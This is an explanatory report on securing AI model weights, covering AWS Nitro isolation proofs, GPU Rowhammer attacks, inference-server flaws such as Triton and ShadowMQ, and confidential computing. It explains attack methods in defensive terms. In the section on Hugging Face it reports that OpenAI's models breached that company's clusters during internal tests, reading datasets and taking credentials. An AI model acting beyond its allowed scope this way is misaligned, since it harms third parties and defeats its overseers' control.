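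Much of the code that AWS removed from the main processors now runs on the cards. The cards also hold the unencrypted keys for storage and network traffic, so a flaw in their firmware could expose those keys. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is even more sensitive because it loads the hypervisor and manages the other firmware. AWS says it has proved that the code that reads control messages on this card is free of memory errors, whatever arrives over the network. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the firmware.

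### No login for operators

AWS staff cannot log in to a Nitro host, as administrators can on an ordinary host. They maintain it through a fixed set of commands, none of which can read a customer's data, and the system logs every use. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS says the protection extends to machines with GPUs and lists model weights among the data that operators must not be able to access.

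The design makes some faults harder to fix. AWS acknowledges that its engineers occasionally can't diagnose a problem on the affected machine and have to reproduce it on separate hardware with the customer's help.

AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, concluded that the design fully supported seven claims, including that the system has no login and logs all administrative access. They compare the potential harm from a malicious user with that from a minor hardware failure.

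NCC Group's evidence came mostly from interviews with AWS engineers and documents that AWS supplied. The reviewers did no practical tests and no detailed code review, and the hypervisor, the cards and physical security were out of scope. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, slides for a June 2026 conference, Wilson (2026) wrote that the review "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". That is accurate only for the design and the seven claims. NCC Group explicitly declined to guarantee that AWS had built the system as described.

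The claim about stored data also applies only to encrypted disks, and customers can choose unencrypted remote ones. The design does not keep out the customer's own staff, and AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends separate measures for that. Without them, someone who stole a laboratory administrator's password could log in to the virtual machine that holds the weights. AWS employees write and approve the hypervisor's code, so customers depend on AWS's internal checks to stop an employee from adding a backdoor.

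### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS did not design the original Nitro Hypervisor for verification. According to Amazon Science, the hypervisor handled business logic and device drivers as well as isolating guests, although AWS states in its design paper that it has no support for peripheral drivers. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a smaller component that only isolates guests. InfoQ (2026) reported that it became generally available in June 2026.

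The engine is a separation kernel, a term the computer scientist John Rushby coined in 1981 for a minimal component that divides a system into isolated compartments. The hypervisor still decides which guests to create and how to allocate memory, but it can no longer access a guest's memory directly. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine mainly controls the tables that translate guest addresses into host addresses. If the engine works as specified, even an attacker who took over the hypervisor could not read a guest's memory.

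AWS wrote the engine in a subset of Rust without some advanced features that make proofs harder. For each operation it verified, the team wrote a contract that specifies what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, one contract covers a request from a guest's virtual processor to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine returns an error and changes nothing else. The team then proved that every verified operation finishes and fulfils its contract, which also rules out memory errors and crashes. Further proofs establish noninterference and show that operations on one guest don't change another guest's private data.

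The proofs cover less than the first announcement suggested. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In June, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* limited this claim to the main requests for starting, running and shutting down a guest. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a more detailed list at a 2026 conference on theorem proving, which adds power management and part of the fault-handling code but leaves PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller for later.

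Both gaps matter for weights. GPUs are usually PCI devices, so the unverified code may include the part that stops one guest's GPU from accessing another guest's memory. Kim found ITScape in KVM's virtual interrupt controller for Arm processors, and the engine runs only on an Arm processor, AWS's Graviton5.

| | seL4 (2009) | Nitro Isolation Engine (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | C and some assembly code | Subset of Rust |
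| Size of proof | 200,000 lines | 330,000 lines |
| Main result | The C code follows its specification | Verified operations follow their specification and keep guests' data separate |
| Not covered | Boot code, assembly code | PCI device management, virtual interrupt controller, some fault handling |
| Assumed correct | Hardware and, at first, the compiler | Hardware and the Rust compiler |

The restriction to Graviton5 also means that the engine doesn't yet protect most weights. The GPU machines that AWS listed in 2024, such as P5 and G6, are older than Graviton5, so they don't have the engine. The first Graviton5 machines are general-purpose servers, which could run an AI agent's programs but would be too slow for a frontier model. For now, the engine is more useful for containing an agent than for protecting the server that holds the weights.

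### What a proof leaves out

A proof doesn't detect mistakes in its own specification. The rule about page tables, for instance, would have let a hypervisor reassign memory without erasing it. Noninterference reduces this risk because it forbids every leak to the observer except those on a list. Some exceptions are necessary, because a hypervisor has to learn, for example, that a guest has stopped. AWS's proof also permits certain information to leave a guest. If the list allowed too much, the proof would still succeed, so people have to review the list, which is easier than reviewing all the code.

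Side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly and often through timing, are harder to cover with a proof. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. An attacker can work out the password character by character by measuring how long the program takes to answer. Similarly, a guest may be able to learn about its neighbour by timing its own use of a shared cache, the fast memory near the processor. A proof about the contents of memory doesn't rule this out unless its model includes time.

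AWS relies instead on how it allocates hardware. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers never use the same processor core at the same time, and on almost all instance types they don't share the caches closest to the core either. Some sizes of virtual machine can share the last-level cache, which serves several cores. Customers can avoid this by reserving the whole machine, as developers of frontier models usually do anyway.

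Reserving a machine doesn't protect against hardware faults. If a fault changes one bit in a translation table, the processor may let a guest use the wrong memory even though the software is correct.

Customers also can't check the engine themselves. AWS has published its general verification tools and a white paper, but Saidi describes giving outside reviewers access to the engine's code and proofs only as a plan. Until that happens, customers have to trust AWS's description of what it has proved. With access, a computer could recheck all 330,000 lines, so reviewers could focus on the specification and the assumptions. Customers would still need evidence that their own machine runs the reviewed code, which attestation is meant to provide.

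For GPU servers, the main objection is that GPU drivers are far larger than seL4, so a full proof is unrealistic for now. The Nitro System partly avoids the problem by assigning each GPU to a guest, whose own operating system runs the driver. Other guests then don't have to trust that driver, as long as the hypervisor and the hardware confine the GPU to its own guest's memory. But the weights are in the same guest as the driver and the serving program, so an attacker who breaks into either can reach them without having to defeat the isolation that AWS has proved.

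### Removing code and proving code

Removing code is usually the better first step. It eliminates every flaw in that code, including ones that a specification would have missed, and takes far less work than a proof. A laboratory with its own servers can remove emulated devices, nested virtualization and remote login without hiring specialists in formal proof, though it may find faults harder to diagnose. But it can't easily copy the Nitro Cards, which AWS designs itself.

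This benefit can fade as users ask for more features, as it did when Firecracker added PCI support. A proof makes such additions harder to overlook, because developers who change verified code must also update the proof. Even so, AWS has released the engine with some functions still unverified, so a customer has to ask which version and which operations a proof covers.

Proofs are most useful for the small amount of privileged code that nobody can remove. AWS had to separate the isolation code from the rest of the hypervisor before verifying it, and the proof was still longer than seL4's. For a laboratory that serves its model on whole machines, the next parts worth verifying are the code that assigns GPUs to guests and the firmware of the cards that hold the keys.

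## The GPU side: drivers, container tools and bit flips in GPU memory

AWS's proofs don't cover the inside of the guest that holds the GPU. There, the GPU's page tables, driver and firmware determine which programs can read the weights in GPU memory. In April 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that an ordinary program could bypass all three on a workstation card and then take over the host.

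### How a program reaches a GPU

A program that uses an Nvidia GPU calls a library, usually part of Nvidia's CUDA platform, and the library passes requests to a driver in the host's kernel. The driver allocates GPU memory, starts work on the chip and moves data in and out. A small processor on the card runs Nvidia's firmware and helps manage the GPU.

Each program on the GPU has its own page tables, which work much like those of an ordinary processor. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tables are entirely in GPU memory, the same memory they protect. Because GPUs exchange data directly with the host, each entry has a field that shows whether the page is in GPU memory or in the host's main memory. Someone who could rewrite the entries could therefore try to reach both memories.

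When enabled, the IOMMU limits the damage to the host by restricting the GPU to the parts of main memory that the kernel has opened to it, mainly buffers shared with the driver. Without this restriction, the GPU can access all of main memory. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the IOMMU is off in default BIOS settings.

Containers add another piece of privileged software. A container has no kernel driver of its own, so a tool on the host, such as Nvidia's Container Toolkit, makes the GPU and the matching libraries available inside it. The tool normally runs as root and may process customer-supplied files. If it followed a misleading file path, it could expose the host's files to the container, and writing the tool in a memory-safe language would not prevent this. Containers that share a GPU also share its driver, so the container boundary does little to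 protect one customer's GPU memory from other customers.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and arrange the cells in rows. When a program reads a row, the chip activates it, which slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows. The chip restores every row's charge regularly, every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs. If a program activates one row often enough between restorations, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so no permission check applies.

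Newer chips detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. But they can track only a few rows at a time, and attackers have learned to evade this tracking by accessing other rows as well.

*GPUHammer* (2025), also from Toronto, demonstrated Rowhammer on an Nvidia GPU about a decade after researchers learned of it in main memory. It reported eight bit flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, but none on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on a laptop's RTX 3080. With those flips, an attacker could make another user's model less accurate but could not read its weights.

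### From a flipped bit to control of the host

A flip in a page table is more useful to an attacker, because it changes which memory a program can access. The driver at first keeps page tables away from users' data. When that area is full, the driver allocates space for new page tables from the same pool as the data. Lin and colleagues found a way to make the driver place one of their program's page tables where they knew a bit would flip. After the flip, an entry in that table pointed to another of the program's page tables. The program could then edit its own page tables to access any page in GPU memory.

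That included the weights of a language model another user was running on the same card. The researchers tested models with about 7 billion weights, or 16 GB, and copying all the weights took about a minute and a half. They used the copies only to identify each model's family, but a thief could have kept them. They also recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though the key was in GPU memory only briefly.

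The attack then moved to the host, with the IOMMU on. The card's firmware sends messages to the driver through a shared buffer in main memory, and each message includes its length. The driver copied messages into a second, 16-entry buffer without checking that they would fit. The researchers' program used the GPU to write a false length into the shared buffer. The driver then wrote past the end of the second buffer, overwriting pointers it was about to use, which let the researchers change kernel memory and become root. This was an out-of-bounds write, the same kind of error as in Firecracker.

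Lin and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. In some, Nvidia's programmers had written a check, but only for debugging, so the released driver did not contain it.

The whole compromise takes less than 20 seconds on the A6000, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. This excludes the search for a bit that flips in a useful place. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, puts the total at 21.9 hours with the 2025 hammering method, nearly all of it spent searching.

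Two other teams announced similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, a day before GPUBreach. Both corrupt the GPU's page tables, at different levels, and both need the IOMMU to be off. Schneier reports that GeForge produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000, and that its demonstration ends with a root shell. heise online's *GPUBreach* says GDDRHammer doesn't get as far as a root shell. The difference is small, since GDDRHammer gives an attacker read and write access to all of the host's memory.

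### Why the IOMMU was not enough

The IOMMU worked as designed in GPUBreach. It restricts which addresses a device can use, but it doesn't check what the device writes there. The driver and the GPU have to share some memory, so the IOMMU must let the GPU write to it. The driver was written as if only Nvidia's firmware could write to that memory, which stopped being true once a user's program controlled the GPU's page tables.

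An attacker could probably exploit this weakness without Rowhammer by gaining the same control of a GPU in some other way, for example through a firmware bug. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack on the host with simulated bit flips on two GPUs that had shown no real ones, an L4 server card and a laptop RTX 3080. It worked with driver versions from 545 to 580.

Safe Rust would have stopped the driver from writing past the end of its buffer, though it can't prevent bit flips. The programmer would still have to copy each message into private memory before checking it, because the GPU could otherwise change the length after the check. Lin and colleagues recommend the same step for the existing driver, and Nvidia could implement it in C.

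A virtual machine could also confine this part of the attack. If the host assigns the whole GPU to a guest, as AWS does, the attacker should become root only in that guest, though any weights there would still be exposed.

The researchers reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025 and then to Google, AWS and Microsoft. Nvidia replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer. Google paid $600, compared with $250,000 for the KVM escape, and heise online takes this as a sign that Google did not consider the danger especially high.

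### What error correction achieves

Nvidia's main advice since 2025 has been to switch on error-correcting code (ECC). The GPU then stores extra bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors. The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The GPU then flips that bit too and continues with the wrong data.

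ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, so some operators leave ECC off. GPUBreach found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Earlier attacks produced so few bit flips that two or three were very unlikely to fall within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor, which researchers reported to Nvidia in April 2026, produces far more flips. It activates the rows next to the target much more often than the decoy rows, whereas earlier attacks activated both about equally often.

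| Attack | Card | Bit flips per GB, with ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The researchers then switched on ECC on their A6000 and hammered four banks. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple-bit flip that it miscorrected without raising an alarm. A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker could cause a crash about once an hour.

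Both kinds of error also led to root access on the host. The triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on, because the GPU kept running normally, while the detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off. After the GPU detects such an error, programs can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds, and the researchers needed less than one millisecond.

ECC still makes the attack much slower. GPUThor takes about a minute on the A6000 with ECC off, including the search, but the search alone took about four days with ECC on. During that time, an operator could notice an unusual number of corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They could test only one card with ECC on, so it is unclear how long the attack would take on others.

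The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia published a new notice on August 21 and that the exploit code is due on November 15. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, noted in its alert that GPUThor has no CVE number. Operators who rely on CVE lists to decide what to fix could therefore miss it.

Other defences deal with the causes. The driver could keep page tables permanently away from users' data, which would make the tables much harder to hammer. Memory chips could count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. In *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, Sims describes a related method in which the chip asks the memory controller to pause. This method is already part of the GDDR6 standard, but operators can't add it to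 cards that lack it.

### Are data-centre GPUs vulnerable?

Frontier models mostly run on data-centre GPUs such as the H200, which use a different type of memory, HBM. Nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100, and GPUThor found none on the A30, both data-centre cards with HBM. GPUThor also failed to flip bits on several cards with other kinds of memory, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

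These results are weak evidence of safety. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each card that resisted, and it suggests that different defences in the chips may require a different pattern of accesses. The A6000 seemed barely vulnerable in 2025, but a year later the same research group produced about 7,000 times as many flips per gigabyte on it. Nvidia's notice also lists newer generations as possibly affected, including Hopper, the H200's generation.

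Data-centre GPUs have better protection against some of the effects of bit flips. From the A100 onwards, they can limit the damage from a detected error to the program that encountered it, so an attacker can't crash the whole card as easily. The latest HBM also has error correction inside the memory chips. Neither measure rules out an undetected triple flip.

The attacker also has to run their own code on the GPU. A remote user of a chatbot can't do this, and on a machine that only serves one model, no other program needs access to the GPU. Shared research machines are a more likely target, as are AI agents that operators allow to run GPU code. A researcher's workstation could also be a target, even if it holds no weights, because root access to it might reveal a password for the servers that do.

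### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, the software defence that Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to make a copy of GPU memory hard to use. Serving programs normally place weights in long continuous stretches, in the order of the model's layers. This layout helped the researchers piece together 11 GB of a model from a raw copy. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It changes the page tables to match, so the serving program can use the weights as before. It also fills spare capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless transfers to slow down anyone copying data over it.

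The CloakLM paper reports tests on L40S cards with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. The reconstruction attack no longer worked within eight hours, even on a 64 MB model. Copying 48 GB over PCIe took more than 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds. The paper also tests an attack that records PCIe traffic, but emulates the recording in software because the real attack needs special hardware. The model copied this way, a simple image classifier, did no better than guessing.

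CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers when it rearranged the pages only occasionally. Each rearrangement took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. If the delay kept growing at that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take about 20 minutes longer to load, though spreading it over many GPUs might reduce this.

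The protection is harder to judge. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, too many to try. But a thief could look for clues in the data. In GPUBreach, simple statistics such as the average and spread of each layer's weights were enough to tell model families apart, and similar measures might show which pages belong together. A thief also isn't limited to eight hours, because they can work on a stolen copy for as long as they like.

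CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and GPU drivers are trustworthy, and that the attacker can't read the page tables. GPUBreach breaks the last assumption. An attacker who can read all of GPU memory can find the tables there and use them to put the pages back in order. Anyone who obtains a complete raw copy of GPU memory may be able to do the same, since the copy would normally include the tables. CloakLM is therefore more convincing against someone who records PCIe traffic or obtains only part of the memory. Jain and colleagues present it as an addition to Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends an enclave to the GPU.

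## The software that stores and serves the model: Triton, vLLM and Hugging Face

CloakLM hides the order of the weights from someone who copies GPU memory, but the serving program still has to read them in the right order. An attacker who takes over that program can read them too, without flipping bits or escaping from a container.

### What an inference server does

An inference server is a program that runs continuously and answers requests over a network. For a language model, it converts each user's text into tokens, groups requests so the GPUs can process them together, and sends back new tokens as the model generates them.

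GPUs need unencrypted weights the whole time they run the model, so the same program may process text from strangers and hold the developer's most valuable file in readable form.

In a commercial service, a gateway usually checks users' accounts and forwards their prompts to the inference server, so users don't contact the server directly. To exploit many of the flaws below, an attacker would first need access to the internal network, for example through a stolen password. Laboratories publish little about their own serving software, so flaws in open-source servers are evidence of likely mistakes but not proof that a particular laboratory has made them.

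### From an error message to control of Triton

Triton is Nvidia's open-source inference server. In August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in it. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, the flaws could let someone who can send requests to the server take it over without having an account.

Triton runs models from many frameworks by passing each request to a matching component, called a backend. The flaws were in the Python backend. Several other backends partly rely on it, so an operator could be vulnerable without having chosen the Python backend.

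The Python backend uses one process, written in C++, to handle requests and another to load and run the model. The two processes exchange data through shared memory, a region both can access directly, which is faster than copying the data. The region has a long, unpredictable name, and the design depended on outsiders not learning that name.

The first flaw revealed the name of Triton's internal shared memory region. If a very large request caused a certain error, Triton included the name in its error message. The second flaw was in a feature that saves time by letting users put large inputs in a shared memory region of their own and send Triton only the region's name. Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the user, so an attacker could send the internal region's name and have Triton read and write its own private memory on their behalf.

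That memory contained pointers and internal messages that the backend trusted. Wiz says an attacker could change them to make the backend access memory outside the region, and could eventually run code and steal models. Wiz did not publish the remaining steps.

Nvidia describes the most serious flaw as an out-of-bounds write, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that two of the three flaws were rated high severity and the third medium. Each rating covers a single flaw rather than the three chained together, so an operator who fixed only critical flaws might have ignored them all.

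Wiz reported the chain on May 15, 2025, and Nvidia released the fix 81 days later, in version 25.07. Operators had to update both the server and the Python backend.

Other researchers found more memory errors in Triton at about the same time. *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes two that an attacker could trigger by sending a web request in pieces. It says they could crash the service and could realistically let an attacker run code. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another out-of-bounds write, in the code that handles internal messages. An attacker without an account could combine it with other flaws to run code as root.

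Safe Rust would have prevented the out-of-bounds writes but not the first two steps of Wiz's chain, because putting a secret in an error message and failing to check who owns a memory region are logic errors. Whether it would have prevented the last step is less clear. Two processes that share memory have the same problem as Firecracker and its guest, because either can change the data at any time, and a Rust version would need some unsafe code to handle that. Wiz also thought an attacker might be able to misuse the internal messages without corrupting memory.

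### Why loading a pickle file can run code

The next group of flaws comes from pickle, Python's built-in tool for saving objects to a file or sending them to another program. None of them involves memory errors.

A pickle file contains the values of saved objects and instructions for rebuilding them. Some instructions tell Python to call a function with specific inputs, which is useful for complicated objects. For example, Python can rebuild a date by calling the function that creates dates. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs commands on the machine. The commands run while the file is loading, before the program can inspect the result.

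Python is a memory-safe language, but a hostile pickle file can run an attacker's code without corrupting memory, because loading a pickle file normally involves calling functions named in the file. A Rust program that ran whatever commands it found in a file would be just as dangerous.

Developers have often saved model weights as pickle files, which can run code when loaded, so loading a stranger's model could mean running the stranger's code. A laboratory can trust weights it trained itself only if nobody has replaced the file. An attacker who could write to the storage server but not read from it could plant a pickle file that ran code on every machine that loaded it, and that code could read the real weights.

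The Safetensors format has no instruction for calling a function, so a model file can't use one to run code when it is loaded. Its header lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the loader only has to copy the blocks into memory. A badly written loader that didn't check the positions could still read out of bounds if one were false, but a memory-safe language would catch that.

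Safetensors covers only the weights, though. Some models come with their own Python code, and an operator who runs that code has to trust its author, whatever format the weights are in.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six frameworks

Programs also use pickle to send each other messages. A large model runs as many processes, often on several machines, and these have to coordinate their work. Many inference frameworks pass messages between them with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

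Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, found in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a network connection that accepted messages from anyone. An attacker who could reach the connection could run code inside the inference server by sending a malicious pickle. Oligo then found nearly the same code in other frameworks and called the pattern ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) covered the full report in November 2025.

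Some developers had copied the code from each other. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular alternative to vLLM, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both. When Oligo published its report, the frameworks had responded as follows:

| Framework | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
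| TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | Still vulnerable |

JSON and msgpack are the more thorough fixes. They carry only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, so a message can't make the receiver call a function. Nvidia's fix uses an HMAC, a code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one process also gets its key. If the messages are still pickles, the attacker can then run code in the other processes.

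Copying also slows repairs, because a fix to vLLM does not change SGLang's copy of the code. Someone has to notice the copy and repair it separately.

It is unclear how many servers were exposed. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and the search couldn't show which programs unpickled the messages, so the number of vulnerable inference servers was probably much lower.

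Oligo also notes that SGLang's GitHub website lists xAI, Nvidia and several large cloud companies as users. That doesn't show that xAI served its best models with the vulnerable code, or that outsiders could have reached that code. An operator can greatly reduce the risk by accepting these messages only from an internal network, although an attacker already on that network could still send them.

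### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores both public and private models and datasets for its users. OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack happened during internal cybersecurity tests.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the intrusion began on a machine that processes datasets and spread to several internal clusters. The intruder read a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and checked that its published software was clean.

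This first statement left open whether private weights stored there had been stolen, since an intruder can copy a model without tampering with it. A later report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. The intruder also read some technical records of search queries.

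Hugging Face based these findings on about 17,600 actions that it recovered from logs. That record is detailed, but it would not include an action that left no trace. The findings also don't prove that the company's access controls protected the models, because the intruder may have had no interest in anyone's weights. The names of the five datasets suggest a connection to the tests OpenAI was running.

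Hugging Face closed the two paths that let a dataset run code on the machine processing it. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

The clean-up was larger than the first statement suggested. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* cites a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that Hugging Face had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Its engineers had trouble telling malicious code from harmless test material that the intruder had left behind, so they rebuilt any system they weren't sure about.

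Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

### Memory safety and privilege separation

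The security failures in Hugging Face's dataset processing and vLLM's message handling did not involve memory errors. Memory safety only makes it harder to take over a program by corrupting its memory. Privilege separation, which divides software into parts and gives each part only the access it needs, limits what an attacker can read after taking over a program by any method.

Firecracker's jailer does this for a VMM, which needs very little access. An inference server is harder to restrict, because the part that runs the model needs the weights. The other parts don't, so an operator could run the code that receives requests and converts text into tokens in a separate process, with no access to the GPUs, the weight files or the storage key. A second process, the worker, would hold the weights and accept only lists of token numbers and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer.

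An attacker who took over the first process could read users' requests and answers, which would be a serious breach. To reach the weights, they would also need a flaw in the worker. The worker's code for handling a list of numbers can be much smaller than the code that handles web requests. The errors Trail of Bits found in Triton depended on how a web request arrived, so in this design they would probably have given an attacker control of only the first process.

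The main drawback is that the two processes have to copy data to each other, which Triton's designers avoided by sharing memory. For text, the overhead should be small, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes up about 400 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token. Images and video are much larger, so sharing memory is more tempting for models that accept them.

Dividing a server into processes gives little protection if one process can control another. Triton's Python backend ran as two processes, but they shared memory that an attacker could change. Unpickling messages is worse, because a hijacked process can send a message that runs code in the worker. An operator who wants to separate the processes has to replace pickle with a data-only format. Adding an HMAC would not be enough, because the hijacked process could sign its own messages.

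Processes on one machine also share a kernel, and an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw could bypass the separation between them. The process that receives requests doesn't need a GPU, so an operator can run it on a separate, much cheaper machine.

The same principle applies to the systems around the server. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends giving programs that process datasets short-lived credentials with few permissions, and isolating the machines that run them from the systems that manage the rest of the network. It also recommends using file formats that can't contain code. At a laboratory, a program that downloads public datasets should have no credentials for the storage that holds the weights.

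None of this protects the weights from someone who controls the worker or administers its host, though limits on outgoing data could slow the theft.

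## Running a model inside a hardware enclave: NVIDIA, Apple and Anthropic designs

An enclave is meant to protect the weights from whoever controls the host, which separate processes don't do. It lets a laboratory run a model on a machine without trusting the machine's operating system, hypervisor or staff. This approach is called confidential computing.

### How encrypted weights reach the GPU

For a large model, the enclave consists of a confidential virtual machine on the processor and one or more GPUs in a matching mode. Nvidia introduced that mode with its Hopper generation. It works only alongside a confidential virtual machine, such as one based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. A typical deployment has six steps:

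1. The laboratory encrypts the weights, stores them, and gives the storage key to a key service that the host's administrators don't control.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's private memory with a temporary key that the host never sees.
3. The processor signs a statement about the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one about its own firmware and settings.
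4. The key service compares these statements with a list of approved versions. If they match, it sends the storage key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them across.
6. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected part of its memory.

An administrator could copy the encrypted file or start a modified virtual machine that sends the weights elsewhere, but the processor's statement would reveal the modification, and the key service would withhold the key. The service also has to check that the statement is recent and comes from the machine it is communicating with. Otherwise, the host could reuse a valid statement from another machine.

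The key service becomes a target, because anyone who can read its keys or add to its list of approved versions can get the weights without attacking the enclave. Gekker and colleagues name managing keys at scale as one possible barrier to using confidential computing in production. They also note that the industry has no common standard for checking statements from different manufacturers' hardware, such as AMD's processors and Nvidia's GPUs.

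### Protecting weights from the host and users from the operator

An AI lab that rents machines may want to hide its weights from the cloud provider, and its users may want to hide their requests from the lab. The same hardware can do both, but a different party has to check the attestation in each case. The lab checks it before releasing the storage key for the weights, and the user's device checks it before sending a request.

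Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple's devices, is mainly intended to protect users' data from Apple itself. Checking that the servers run approved software is useful only if users or independent researchers know what that software does. A design like this might not protect the weights from the operator's staff, who may have access to another copy.

In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on the design principles and security risks of confidential inference, which means running a model inside an enclave. Gekker and colleagues write that confidential inference in general has to keep requests and answers encrypted outside the enclave and prevent the host from reading the weights in GPU memory. They report that Anthropic is working with Amazon on such systems, and OpenAI with Microsoft.

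### How an Nvidia GPU starts in confidential mode

Nvidia has published only general descriptions of its confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study by IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out more of the details. They modified Nvidia's open-source drivers to record how the drivers communicated with an H100 GPU, and compared the results with the company's patents. They identified these main components:

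| Component | Role in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor | Checks and starts the firmware of the GPU System Processor |
| GPU System Processor | Manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver |
| Secure Processor | Checks signed commands, wipes memory and, according to Nvidia's patents, sets up the protected memory and produces attestation statements |
| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt data as it leaves or enters protected memory |

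The GPU begins by checking its own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, and on some machines a separate security chip also checks that processor's firmware. The processor then verifies Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware, which the driver supplies. Someone who controls the host can therefore supply altered firmware, but the GPU should refuse to run it.

The GPU System Processor and the driver in the virtual machine then agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different purposes and directions. The eight copy engines use 32 of these keys, four each. The driver has one key for data entering the GPU and one for data leaving it, and ordinary programs have a separate pair.

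In confidential mode, the GPU blocks most of the host's access to its control registers, which hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register area in 4-byte steps, which took about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned usable values in normal mode, compared with only 1,042 in confidential mode. Nvidia hasn't explained what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving those 1,042 readable is safe.

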